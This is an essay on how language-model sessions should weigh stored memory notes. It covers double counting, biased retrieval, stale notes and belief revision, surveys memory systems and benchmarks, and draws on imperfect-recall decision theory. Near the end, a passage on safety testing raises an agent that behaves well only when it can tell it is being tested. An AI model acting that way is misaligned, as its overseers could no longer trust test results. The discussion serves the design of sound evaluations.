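Skyrms's reply assumes that the assistant can't decide on Monday not to bet on Wednesday. That is reasonable for a person, but the operator of a language model can make that decision for it. The manufacturer could program its trading software to reject any offer below 80 cents for a delivery ticket once a notice has arrived. The bookmaker's plan would then fail, because the software would in effect conditionalize for the model. The manufacturer would first have to discover the gap by running copies, as the bookmaker does.

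It would also have to decide that 0.80 is the better credence. If late suppliers send dispatch notices more often than the assistant assumed on Monday, 0.70 could be closer to the truth, and the software would turn down good offers. Skyrms agrees with Levi and Maher that rationality doesn't require coherence at all costs. For example, hearing the Sirens will make Ulysses certain that it is safe to approach them, but rationality doesn't require him to be certain of this before he sails.

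## What a later session may conclude from stored memory

In the trading examples, Monday's and Wednesday's sessions had no record of each other. With a memory store, Wednesday's session may have Monday's note, "supplier probably on time, 60%", in its context. The note is more like a message from a colleague than a memory, because Wednesday's session never saw Monday's evidence and can't tell how Monday's session weighed it.

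### Notes as testimony

Philosophers use the term testimony for what people learn from other people's statements. Someone who hears that a shipment will be late learns, strictly speaking, only that the speaker said so. How much this supports a delay depends on when the speaker would say such a thing. The same goes for a retrieved note. It is evidence that an earlier session wrote it and that the search routine, or retriever, chose it, so its likelihood ratio is

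P(this note appears in the context | on time) / P(this note appears in the context | late)

Both probabilities must also account for everything else in the context. Suppose the context already contains the report from which Monday's session drew its conclusion. Having read that report, Monday's session would have written the same note whether or not the brackets were going to arrive. The ratio is therefore 1, and the note should not change the later session's belief.

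In other cases the ratio is harder to work out. It depends on whether two notes rest on the same report, which notes the retriever did not return, how much confidence the earlier session assigned to its conclusion, and what has changed since, but many memory systems store only the conclusion.

### Counting one report several times

Suppose a freight agent reports that the brackets are on schedule, and that this report is three times as likely if the brackets will arrive on time as if they will be late. A session that starts with a credence of 0.50 in on-time arrival should move to 0.75. It stores this credence along with the sentence "supplier on schedule". A second session retrieves both, mistakes the sentence for a report from a different agent, and moves to 0.90. A third does the same and reaches 0.96, although no new evidence has arrived since the first report.

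Each session applied Bayes' theorem correctly to what it mistook for new evidence. A model makes the same mistake when it treats its own reasoning as evidence, but the mistake is harder to detect across sessions because the new context may not show where a stored sentence came from.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can avoid this when the text states where each report comes from. The model gets a yes/no question, such as whether a package is authentic, along with a list of reports and each source's record of right and wrong measurements. Each report contains a new observation, passes on an earlier one, or does both. The correct answer counts every distinct observation once, however many reports repeat it.

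In their set-up, one observation from a source with *c* right and *w* wrong measurements has a likelihood ratio of (*c* + 1) / (*w* + 1). A source with five right and one wrong therefore has a ratio of 3, like the freight agent. If a second report agrees with the first, the effect depends on its origin:

| Second report | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first observation | 3 | 0.75 |
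| New observation from the same source | 7 | 0.875 |
| New observation from another source with the same record | 9 | 0.90 |

Two observations from the same source provide less evidence than two from different sources because the source's reliability is uncertain. If the first observation was wrong, the source is probably less reliable than its record suggests, and the second is more likely to be wrong too. Similarly, two sessions of the same model provide less evidence than two sessions of different models, even when they read different documents, because a weakness in the weights affects both.

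The researchers trained two versions each of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The baseline version learned the correct probabilities for seven kinds of text. The other version was also trained to leave its answer unchanged after a copy, and to move it by the right amount after a new observation, however many copies came before. Each version then received a chain of eight copies, each quoting the model's own previous answer. The baseline's log odds moved by an average of 1.01 for Qwen and 1.11 for Phi, enough to turn 50% into 73% and 75%. With the extra training, they moved by 0.09 and 0.12, enough to turn 50% into about 52% and 53%.

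Another test kept a report's author and content fixed and changed only whether it was described as a new observation or a copy. The baselines' answers differed between the two by only about 3% of the correct amount for Qwen and 7% for Phi, compared with 78% and 77% after the extra training. But none of the baselines' seven kinds of training text included a copied report, so the result is better evidence of what training can achieve than of how badly an ordinary assistant would do.

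Huang and colleagues also simulated users who passed on more copies of the model's conclusion when the model was more confident. The extra training reduced three measures of error by 65% to 91%. However, the text always correctly identified which items were copies, and a memory store can do this only if the write step recorded it.

A memory store could prevent double counting by keeping, with each conclusion, a list of the original observations behind it. A session that retrieves two conclusions would then merge their lists and count each observation once. If the store has only the conclusions, even a perfect reasoner can't tell whether they share evidence, and so whether together they support a probability of 0.75 or 0.90.

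### Notes the retriever leaves behind

Suppose the store holds reports from ten freight agents, five favourable and five unfavourable. Each favourable report multiplies the odds by three, and each unfavourable one divides them by three, so all ten together leave the credence at 0.50. If the retriever returns only two reports, both favourable, a session that updates on these alone arrives at 0.90.

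Whether 0.90 is a mistake depends on how the retriever selected the reports. If it drew two at random, 0.90 is the right credence for a session that has only those two. Two random draws from this record will both be favourable 22% of the time by chance, without any error in the session's reasoning.

If the retriever returns two favourable reports whenever it can find them, they should raise the session's credence much less. Suppose each agent is right 75% of the time. At least two of the ten reports will be favourable in more than 99.9% of cases where the brackets will be on time, but also in 76% of cases where they will be late. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.32, and the credence should rise from 0.50 to 0.57.

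The usual way to condition on evidence is to discard every possibility the evidence rules out and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Grünwald and Halpern (2003) show in *Updating Probabilities* that this is correct only if the observation was equally likely under every remaining possibility, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. Drawing two of the ten reports at random meets this condition, because any given pair has a 1 in 45 chance of being drawn whatever the other eight contain.

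The retriever that looks for favourable reports doesn't meet the condition. If all ten reports are favourable, it again has a 1 in 45 chance of returning a given pair, but if only those two are favourable, it is certain to return them. The observation is therefore much more likely when most of the record is unfavourable, and the usual method doesn't account for this. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that coarsening at random doesn't hold very often.

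Retrievers select notes close in meaning to the question, so the question's wording can affect what comes back. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined this in LightMem, a memory system, using conversations in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date. When a question mentioned the earlier fact, for example by asking whether a user still cycles to work, LightMem ranked the old note first in 88.2% of cases and the new one first in 5.2%. When a question mentioned neither fact, as in a request for a commuting plan, the shares were 25.5% and 20.2%.

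A store can avoid some of this by selecting notes by date, regardless of what they conclude, or by always returning the strongest notes on both sides. It could also update a running credence as each of the ten reports arrives and keep only that credence, so there are no notes to select from. But the write step must then assess each report correctly, because later sessions won't have access to the reports.

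### Verdicts without their uncertainty

A summary can also leave out how sure the earlier session was. Suppose Monday's session has a credence of 0.60 in delivery by Friday and stores "supplier will be on time". Wednesday's session reads this as near certainty, say 0.95, and then sees a storm warning that is three times as likely if the brackets will be late. The correct credence is 0.33, but Wednesday's session arrives at 0.86 and may not order a backup batch. (A store with little space has to leave something out, and the next section discusses what is best to keep.)

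Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, point out that a stored conclusion can prevent its own correction. In their example, an agent calls an online service, gets several timeouts, and stores the conclusion that the service has failed. The agent avoids the service in later sessions, so it never gets the successful response that would show the service was only limiting traffic temporarily.

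Their system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions about the same matter, each with its own number, and returns them together. An observation that supports a candidate with strength Δ raises its number *p* by a rule called noisy-OR:

new *p* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ)

A candidate's number can't go above 0.99. A candidate at 0.70 rises to 0.91 after an observation of strength 0.70, and to 0.97 after another. If an observation supports a competing candidate instead, the number drops to 0.25.

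This keeps the alternatives in view, but the numbers are only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence. The rule treats every supporting observation as independent, so a copy of an earlier observation raises the number as much as new evidence does. New candidates start at 0.70 or higher even if the evidence is weak. A candidate ends at 0.25 after ten supporting observations and then a contrary one, but can end at 0.99 if the contrary one comes first. Liao and colleagues describe the numbers as confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities.

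On LoCoMo, a set of questions about conversations with up to 35 sessions, BeliefMem scored 42.4 out of 100 with GPT-4o-mini for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with a published score of 41.0 for Mem0. BeliefMem also completed 59% of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, compared with 54% for the best competing memory system and 22% for the same model without memory.

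BeliefMem's LoCoMo score fell from 42.4 to 22.6 when it stored single conclusions instead of candidates with probabilities. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of keeping uncertainty. Mem0 also stores single conclusions, and it scored 35.2 when the researchers ran it themselves, so the reduced version of BeliefMem must have lacked something else that Mem0 has. In a more direct test, the researchers put false conclusions into the store before the agent received a mixture of valid and noisy observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of the false conclusions as a memory without probabilities.

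### When probabilities in memory do not help

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) reports a much less favourable result on the same benchmark. Singh's system, Nous, keeps a probability distribution for each attribute of a person or thing, such as someone's employer, and updates it by Bayes' theorem. Each statement has a reliability *r*. When an attribute has two possible values, a statement multiplies the odds of the value it supports by *r* / (1 − *r*), so a reliability of 0.75 triples the odds, as the freight agent's report did.

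Singh replaced the Bayesian update with a rule that keeps the newest value. On 385 questions from three LoCoMo conversations, accuracy as scored by a judging model rose from 69.6% to 72.5%, and word overlap fell from 36.8 to 36.3. The Bayesian update had therefore added no measurable benefit. Most facts in LoCoMo come up once or change without dispute, so the newest value is usually right.

Nous also gave every statement the same reliability, so it couldn't tell a rumour from a confirmation. Singh added a step that estimates reliability from the speaker's wording. Confident statements averaged 0.95, and statements with words like "maybe" averaged 0.23. The next test used 60 invented scenarios about a value that people describe with varying confidence and sometimes wrongly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the current value:

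| Scenario | Nous with reliability | Newest value | Most frequent value | Model reading all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, some false statements | 100 | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Reliable and unreliable statements conflict | 100 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Clear change of value | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Recent change of value | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Confident statements false, hesitant ones true | 0 | 42 | 50 | 17 |

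Singh designed the first four groups so that confident statements are more likely to be true. The lead over a model that reads every statement is also small, at five scenarios if the groups are equal in size. The last row shows the results when confidence is misleading.

Singh also tried limiting a statement's reliability according to the channel it came through, mainly to defend against planted memories, which a later section covers. Even without an attack, the limit lowered accuracy from 100% to 54% on average when true corrections came through a low-trust channel.

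Probabilities in memory are useful when statements conflict and the store has some sound indication of which to trust. For facts that come up once, a dated list is enough. Some questions, such as which subjects someone has painted over the years, have no single current answer. When Singh removed the feature that lists every past value, judged accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 69.6% to 66.6%, so the list was more useful there than the Bayesian update.

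### Notes that have quietly expired

A note can become outdated even if it is accurate, comes from a good source and includes its uncertainty. Chao and colleagues tested this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier one without openly contradicting it. In half of them, both remarks concern the same matter. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, the effect is indirect, as when someone who cycles to work breaks a leg.

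The researchers hid the two conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three questions about each scenario in separate calls. One asked directly whether the old fact still held. Another took the old fact for granted, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third mentioned neither fact but depended on the new one, such as a request for a commuting plan. These are the percentages of responses that passed, averaged over both halves of the benchmark:

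| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Neither fact mentioned | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

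Gemini could usually tell that a fact had expired when asked directly, but it accepted the same fact in most cases when a question assumed it was still true. It also had more trouble with indirect effects, scoring 92% on direct questions when the earlier and later remarks concerned the same matter and 69% when they didn't. The newest models in the test are from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

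Some scenarios are less clear-cut than the scoring implies. In one example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the benchmark treats this as proof that the user has moved away. The user could be on holiday. A sensible reader would become less confident that the user still lives in Portland without ruling it out, but pass-or-fail scoring gives no credit for that.

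Failing to find the new remark explains only part of the problem. LightMem retrieved it for 77.5% of the direct questions and still failed on 56.1% of those. When the question assumed the old fact was still true, LightMem failed 99.0% of the time even after retrieving the new remark. The write step had usually kept the old note as valid alongside the new one. When the new remark arrived, the old note was among the three closest entries in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those old notes for updating.

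Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of an outdated note. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements override lower-numbered ones. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in every new error the model gave the outdated answer.

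The current facts in this test are invented, while the outdated ones often match general knowledge. For example, the models first read that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and then that Thomas Kyd did. Their errors could therefore come from knowledge in the weights as much as from confusion about dates. The weights contain no knowledge of a supplier's schedule, so a stale note about the brackets might cause fewer errors.

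A session can also make the opposite mistake and record a change that has no basis in evidence. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, built 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions about a user's opinions on health, politics, personal values and products. Between sessions, the user may keep an opinion, change it because of new evidence, or contradict an earlier statement. In some sessions no evidence arrives, but the conversation gives the model an opportunity to push the user towards another view. One of their measures of how well a model follows a justified change is

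1 − (distance from the model's estimate to the user's new opinion) / (distance the user's opinion moved)

A perfect estimate scores 1, and a model that keeps the user's old opinion scores 0. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found a trade-off: models that adapted strongly to the user resisted drift poorly, while models that kept to the facts missed legitimate changes of mind. These are old models, but the same trade-off affects any rule for expiring notes, since a rule that discards notes more readily will also discard more notes that are still true.

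### Records that a later session can withdraw

CUPMem, the system with the highest overall score in the table, decides which notes are still valid before anyone asks a question. After each new session, a model checks the notes that the session might affect, including those on related matters, and marks each as valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. Later answers can rely only on notes that are still valid. Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem after studying the other systems' failures on the same benchmark, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere. On questions that mentioned neither fact, Gemini with no memory system did better than CUPMem.

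If the write step wrongly marks a note as outdated, the system needs a way to restore it. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a client whose budget is $30,000. A message raises it to $50,000, and a week later the client withdraws that figure as an error. A store that overwrites old notes has lost the $30,000 figure, while one that keeps everything may not show that the $50,000 replaced it.

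The P-Mem system chooses a current value when each observation arrives, but keeps the old value and a link between the two. If someone withdraws the current value, P-Mem follows the link and restores the previous one. It can also leave a conflict between two reports open until further evidence resolves it.

The test used messages about the location of a household object and a model with 4 billion parameters. When a message withdrew a mistaken location without repeating the earlier one, P-Mem restored the earlier location every time it had recorded the mistaken update, but never did so if the old values had been deleted. When two reports conflicted and a later check settled the question, P-Mem answered correctly in 97.9% of 140 cases. With a store that kept the reports as plain text, the model noticed the conflict almost as often, but answered correctly after the check in only 57.1% of cases.

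P-Mem also always gave the current location after eight successive moves. A model that had to work it out from ten retrieved messages was right 25% of the time, although nearly all the relevant messages were in its context. When given the relevant messages in order of arrival, it was right 94.3% of the time. The retriever had sorted the messages by similarity to the question, which lost the order of events.

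The benefits were smaller in ordinary conversation. On 78 questions about facts that had changed, removing outdated passages from the retriever's results reduced outdated answers from 23.6% to 10.9%, but accuracy also fell from 69.2% to 65.4% because some of the removed passages were still needed. Accuracy fell more, from 29.3% to 15.2%, on questions that required adding things up, such as how many films a user has watched. The software can treat each new film as replacing the previous one.

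Withdrawing a note may also affect other notes in the store. Suppose one of Monday's notes, "truck booked for Thursday", supports another, "brackets likely by Friday", and a third records that the buyer used this estimate in deciding not to order a backup batch. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store such notes as a graph with links for "supports" and "used by". When a message reports a new truck date, their software marks the old booking as superseded, the delivery estimate as needing verification, and the decision about the backup batch as historical. All three notes stay in the store, so a later session can still look up what the buyer planned on Monday.

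PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, three for each of 100 cases. The best alternative, a system modelled on A-MEM, made 29. The entire gap came from questions that took an outdated fact for granted, which PACMI has a separate check for. Without that check, its errors on the 100 questions of this type rose from 3 to 50. Without the step that follows links to dependent notes, it made 11 errors across all 300 questions, but the increase from 3 could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

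This is weak evidence for following the links, but the test had little chance of showing a benefit. Each case had only six old notes, and the context had room for five entries, so the new evidence was nearly always in the answering model's context and the model could work out the consequences without the links. The links might be more useful in a store with thousands of notes. Wang and colleagues also supplied the links by hand, whereas a real system would have to infer them from text.

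The test gave a clearer result on overwriting. A version that rewrote old notes in place answered 42% of the questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly.

### Retraction in the theory of belief revision

*On the Logic of Theory Change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) presents a theory, known as AGM, of how beliefs should change when new information contradicts them. The theory deals with full beliefs, not credences. A belief set *K* contains everything the agent accepts and everything that logically follows from it.

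The theory has three operations. Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds the claim *p* and its consequences. Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, gives up enough beliefs that *p* no longer follows. Revision, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* while keeping the beliefs consistent, and it combines the other two:

*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ not-*p*) + *p*

The agent first gives up whatever implies that *p* is false, then adds *p*. The result must satisfy six basic postulates. It must include its own logical consequences, include *p*, and include nothing beyond *K* + *p*. It must also equal *K* + *p* if *p* was consistent with *K*, be consistent unless *p* contradicts itself, and stay the same if *p* is replaced with a logically equivalent statement.

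Double counting can't occur in this theory, because revising by something the agent already believes changes nothing. But since the result of revising by *p* must include *p*, the agent has to accept every new claim, even one from a poor source. P-Mem departs from this rule when it doesn't decide between two conflicting reports.

A belief set also doesn't record earlier beliefs. Someone who thought the client's budget was $30,000 and someone who thought it was $40,000 can end up with the same belief set after revising to $50,000. If $50,000 turns out to be wrong, the belief set doesn't determine which figure to restore. P-Mem can restore the right one because its links record information that a belief set doesn't contain.

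AGM doesn't require an agent to give up a conclusion when it gives up the reason for it. Suppose the agent believes that the truck is coming on Thursday and that, if it does, the brackets will arrive by Friday. It concludes that the brackets will arrive by Friday. If it later gives up the belief about the truck, it may keep the conclusion, because the conclusion doesn't imply that the truck is coming. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, record the reasons for each belief and withdraw the belief when it has no reason left. Wang and colleagues describe PACMI as a system of this kind, but it marks an unsupported conclusion as needing verification instead of withdrawing it, which allows for the possibility that another truck will bring the brackets.

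An expired note also calls for a different response from a mistaken one. In 1991, Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguished revision, which corrects beliefs about an unchanged world, from update, which records a change in the world. A stored budget of $30,000 is still the right answer to a question about February if the client raised the budget in March, but not if the figure was a typing error. P-Mem has separate labels for the two cases.

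Conditionalization alone cannot retract evidence. A session that conditions on "the truck is coming on Thursday" gives that claim a credence of 1, and further conditioning can never lower it. A session that treats the note as testimony avoids this problem because it conditions on the fact that the note exists, which remains true even if the note is wrong. If the freight agent's report raised the credence in on-time delivery from 0.50 to 0.75, and the session then learns that the agent was looking at another supplier's schedule, the report is equally likely whether the brackets will be on time or late. Ordinary conditionalization then returns the credence to 0.50, provided the store still records which report the 0.75 came from.

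## Forgetting, restarts and identical copies

If the memory store has deleted the record of which report a credence came from, a later session has less information than an earlier one. Conditionalization only describes how to respond to new information, so an agent that expects to forget will violate both it and the Reflection principle.

### Forgetting a dinner

William Talbott gave the standard example in *Two Principles of Bayesian Epistemology* (1991). A man is certain that he is eating spaghetti for dinner. He has spaghetti at about one dinner in ten, and he knows that in a year he will have forgotten this dinner. His credence that he had spaghetti on this date will then be about 0.10.

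Reflection requires his present credence to match the one he expects to have later, so he would have to give spaghetti a 10% chance while eating it. His credence a year later violates conditionalization, because conditioning can never lower a credence of 1. Supposing that he learned something the example leaves out doesn't help. *Superconditioning* (2024) proves that a shift from one set of credences to several possible later ones can count as conditionalization in some larger space of possibilities if and only if it satisfies a generalized form of Reflection, and a credence of 1 that is sure to become 0.10 violates that condition.

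A bookmaker can profit from this with two trades. During dinner, the man buys a ticket that pays 1 euro if he had spaghetti that night, at his fair price of 1 euro. A year later he sells it back for 10 cents, a guaranteed loss of 90 cents.

The bookmaker's knowledge helps us judge whether the loss shows irrationality. In the dispatch notice example, the bookmaker could win without knowing anything about the delivery that the assistant didn't. Here the bookmaker remembers the dinner, which the man has forgotten. Suppose the bookmaker instead had to offer 10 cents for a spaghetti ticket every year, whatever the dinner had been. The bookmaker would gain 90 cents in one case out of ten and lose 10 cents in the other nine, which averages to zero. So 10 cents is the right price for someone who has forgotten the dinner, and the bookmaker profits only by choosing when to make the offer.

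The man's sure loss therefore arises because he forgets while somebody else remembers, and neither of his credences is irrational. This fits Briggs's view that a Dutch book against someone who violates Reflection can reveal justified self-doubt instead of incoherence. A note about the dinner could be worth at most the same 90 cents to him in this trade. The operator of a memory-augmented model decides what the store keeps, so if one line of text would have prevented a large loss, the fault lies in the store's design and not in how the later session updates.

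Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, keeps the original principle for learning and adds a backward-looking one for forgetting. On a natural application of the new principle, a man who finds a diary entry showing he was once certain he had eaten spaghetti should become certain again. Similarly, Wednesday's session could adopt Monday's stored credence if Monday's session had all the relevant evidence that Wednesday's has, and more.

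### The road to Shangri-La

Frank Arntzenius showed in 2003 that conditionalization can fail even for someone who forgets nothing. In his example, the guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin and send a traveller by the mountains if it lands heads or by the sea if it lands tails. If the traveller comes by sea, the guardians replace the memory of that journey at the gate with a memory of the mountains. They do nothing to a traveller who comes by the mountains.

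Everyone in Shangri-La therefore remembers the mountains, so the memory is no evidence about which route a traveller took. A traveller's credence in having come by the mountains should apparently be 1/2. But a traveller who did come by the mountains was certain of the route a minute before arriving, still remembers it accurately, and learned nothing surprising at the gate.

*I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* uses the story to ask whether belief should fit only the evidence someone has now or also the evidence they had before. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz considers a traveller who is on the mountain path and can choose how the gate will change their credence. This traveller should plan to stay certain that they took this path, because that makes their later credence as accurate as possible.

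The answer changes if the plan has to be made before the coin toss. Let *x* be the credence in the mountain route after the gate, and measure its inaccuracy by squared error. On the mountain path, the expected error is (1 − *x*)², which is lowest at *x* = 1. Before the toss, if the same *x* must be used for both routes, the expected error is ½(1 − *x*)² + ½*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 1/2.

Only the second calculation is available to a language model. A human traveller might still feel certain after passing through the gate, but a session has only its weights and context, and both routes lead to the same context. Suppose the store contains the line "supplier passed inspection", and a fault in the write step would have produced the same line after a failed inspection. The line may be accurate, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so a session with information about the fault should ignore it.

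### Two sessions that receive the same text

Game theorists say a decision maker has imperfect recall when it no longer has information it once had. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, distinguish two forms. A forgetful agent has lost an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, while an absent-minded agent can't tell whether it has already made the decision it is facing.

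Stateless sessions can easily be absent-minded in this sense. Suppose a supplier offers the manufacturer a batch of brackets on Tuesday and, if the manufacturer doesn't accept, makes a better offer on Wednesday. Each offer starts a new session with identical text and no date, and the assistant must accept or wait. The manufacturer gains nothing if the assistant accepts on Tuesday, €400 if it accepts on Wednesday, and €100 if it waits both times.

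This has the same structure as the absent-minded driver problem, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. The driver comes to two identical motorway exits and should take the second, but on reaching an exit can't remember whether there was an earlier one.

Both sessions have the same weights and text, so they have the same probability *p* of waiting. The assistant accepts on Wednesday with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and waits both times with probability *p*², which gives an expected gain of

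4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. An assistant that always waits gains 1, and one that always accepts gains 0, so the best policy is random. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, note that a lone decision maker with perfect recall can always do as well without randomizing. At temperature 0, both sessions would make the same choice, and the manufacturer could gain at most 1.

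### Planning in advance and choosing on the spot

A problem appears when a model tries to check this policy during a session. With *p* = 2/3, every run has a Tuesday session and two thirds of runs also have a Wednesday session. Three out of five sessions are therefore on Tuesday, so the model could reasonably have a credence of 3/5 that it is Tuesday.

Suppose the session now looks for a better probability of waiting, *q*, to apply to itself and any later session. If today is Tuesday, the expected gain is 4*q* − 3*q*². If today is Wednesday, it is 4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*. Weighting the two by the session's credences gives

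3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*) = 8/5 + 6*q*/5 − 9*q*²/5

This is highest at *q* = 1/3, where it is 9/5, compared with 8/5 at the planned policy, so the session seems to do better by switching. But if every session reasons this way and waits with probability 1/3, the manufacturer's expected gain falls from 4/3 to 1. Nobody has learned anything unexpected since making the plan, because it was certain from the start that some session would face this choice.

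The calculation mistakenly counts Wednesday's decision twice, once as a future decision in a Tuesday session and once as the present decision in a Wednesday session. This makes the benefit of accepting on Wednesday look larger than it is.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry removed the conflict in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997). In their analysis, as Fox and colleagues describe it, the driver at an exit controls only the present action, not future ones. The session should therefore treat the other session's probability of waiting as fixed at 2/3 and compare its own two options:

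| Present action | If today is Tuesday (credence 3/5) | If today is Wednesday (credence 2/5) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Wait | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

The two options are equally good, so the session gains nothing by departing from the plan. Both figures are higher than 4/3 because they are averages over sessions instead of runs, and the runs that reach Wednesday, which gain more on average, contain two sessions.

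The session can also avoid the conflict by assuming that the other session will choose as it does. This assumption comes from evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what choosing it indicates about other things, including the choices of identical copies. Causal decision theory, like Aumann, Hart and Perry's analysis, counts only what the action causes. If the session reasons evidentially and also weights each complete run by its probability, regardless of how many sessions the run contains, the expected gain from *q* is again 4*q* − 3*q*², which is highest at *q* = 2/3.

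Tewolde and colleagues call the rule that counts sessions generalized thirding and the rule that counts runs generalized double halving. The best advance plan always passes the on-the-spot check if causal decision theory is combined with thirding, or evidential decision theory with double halving. The calculation that led to 1/3 combined thirding with evidential decision theory, because it counted sessions while letting one choice determine several.

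Each pairing is partly right for a language model. The random draw in one session does not affect the draw in another, but a change to the weights or the standing instructions would change the probability of waiting in both. Anyone who designs or trains the assistant should therefore evaluate the policy as a whole.

### Plans that pass the check but are not the best

A policy can pass the on-the-spot check and still be bad. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two decisions, where the second decision maker has forgotten the first choice. In the manufacturer's terms, one session orders brackets and another orders bolts, each in metric or imperial sizes. Two metric orders gain 2, two imperial orders gain 1, and a mismatch gains nothing. Always ordering imperial sizes passes the check because neither session can do better by switching alone, although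 switching together would double the gain. The gap between the two policies grows without limit as the gain from two metric orders increases.

The two decision theories can also disagree about which policies pass. Tewolde and colleagues consider a driver with three identical exits who gains 6 by taking the third and nothing otherwise. If the driver's policy is to always exit, driving on once would only mean taking the second exit, which also gains the driver nothing, so the policy passes the causal check. An evidential reasoner would consider changing the policy at every exit. Driving on with probability 1/2 at each exit gives an expected gain of 6 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75, so always exiting fails the evidential check.

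Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2022 that these policies form a hierarchy. The best advance plan always passes the evidential check, and every policy that passes the evidential check passes the causal one. In the 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues work out how hard each kind is to find:

- The expected gain is always a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions, as 4*p* − 3*p*² was, and any polynomial can be the expected gain in some problem of this kind. Finding the best plan is therefore NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This is true even when the agent can't tell any of its decisions apart.
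- The policies that pass the causal check are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the polynomial. At such a point, no tiny allowed change in the probabilities improves the expected gain at a first approximation. Standard methods that improve a policy in small steps can find these points, and in 2024 Tewolde and colleagues added that a moderately precise solution takes only polynomial time.
- In general, policies that pass the evidential check are hard to find even approximately. The difference between the two checks disappears if no session can face the same decision twice in one run.

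*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in practice on 61 problems. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best solution when it finishes, finished only on tiny problems. Regret matching, a family of methods that researchers had used mainly for games such as poker, found policies that pass the causal check. It was often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent, and its policies were at least as good.

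A shared random number is sometimes enough to coordinate the sessions. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks a side twice, forgets the first choice, and fails unless the two choices match. If the shooter chooses at random each time, the choices often differ, and if the shooter always picks left, the goalkeeper can block every shot. Using one coin toss for both choices solves the problem, but the result then acts as a form of memory. A shared random number would backfire with the supplier's two offers, because the sessions would both accept or both wait, and the manufacturer could never gain the 4. An operator who runs several copies of a model has to work out whether their choices should vary together or independently.

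### Why this theory suits AI agents

Economists long treated the absent-minded driver as a curiosity because people don't forget according to rules. Tewolde and colleagues argue that AI agents do, because designers decide what an agent keeps in memory, and that designers often have good reasons to make an agent forget. Their example is a driving assistant that takes over when the driver makes a serious mistake. It has to judge how good the driver is, but privacy rules forbid it from storing information about them. Other agents run at many sites that can't always communicate, or as many copies that lack the information the others have just gained.

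Safety testing is another application. A simulated test is informative only if the agent can't tell it from real use, because otherwise the agent might behave well only during the test. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the agent must also forget whether it has been in a simulation before. An agent in real use is then in the driver's position, because it can't tell whether it is being tested.

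Tewolde and colleagues also hold that an AI agent should judge each choice by its effect on the expected gain calculated at the start of the run, not on the gain expected from the current session onward. Suppose that only 1% of runs reach a certain session, and that changing the action there would gain 1. The change is worth 1 when calculated from that session, but 0.01 when calculated from the start of the run. Tewolde and colleagues accept that people may care about their current selves. For an assistant that trades for a manufacturer, calculating from the start of the run is more convincing, because the manufacturer receives all of the gain.

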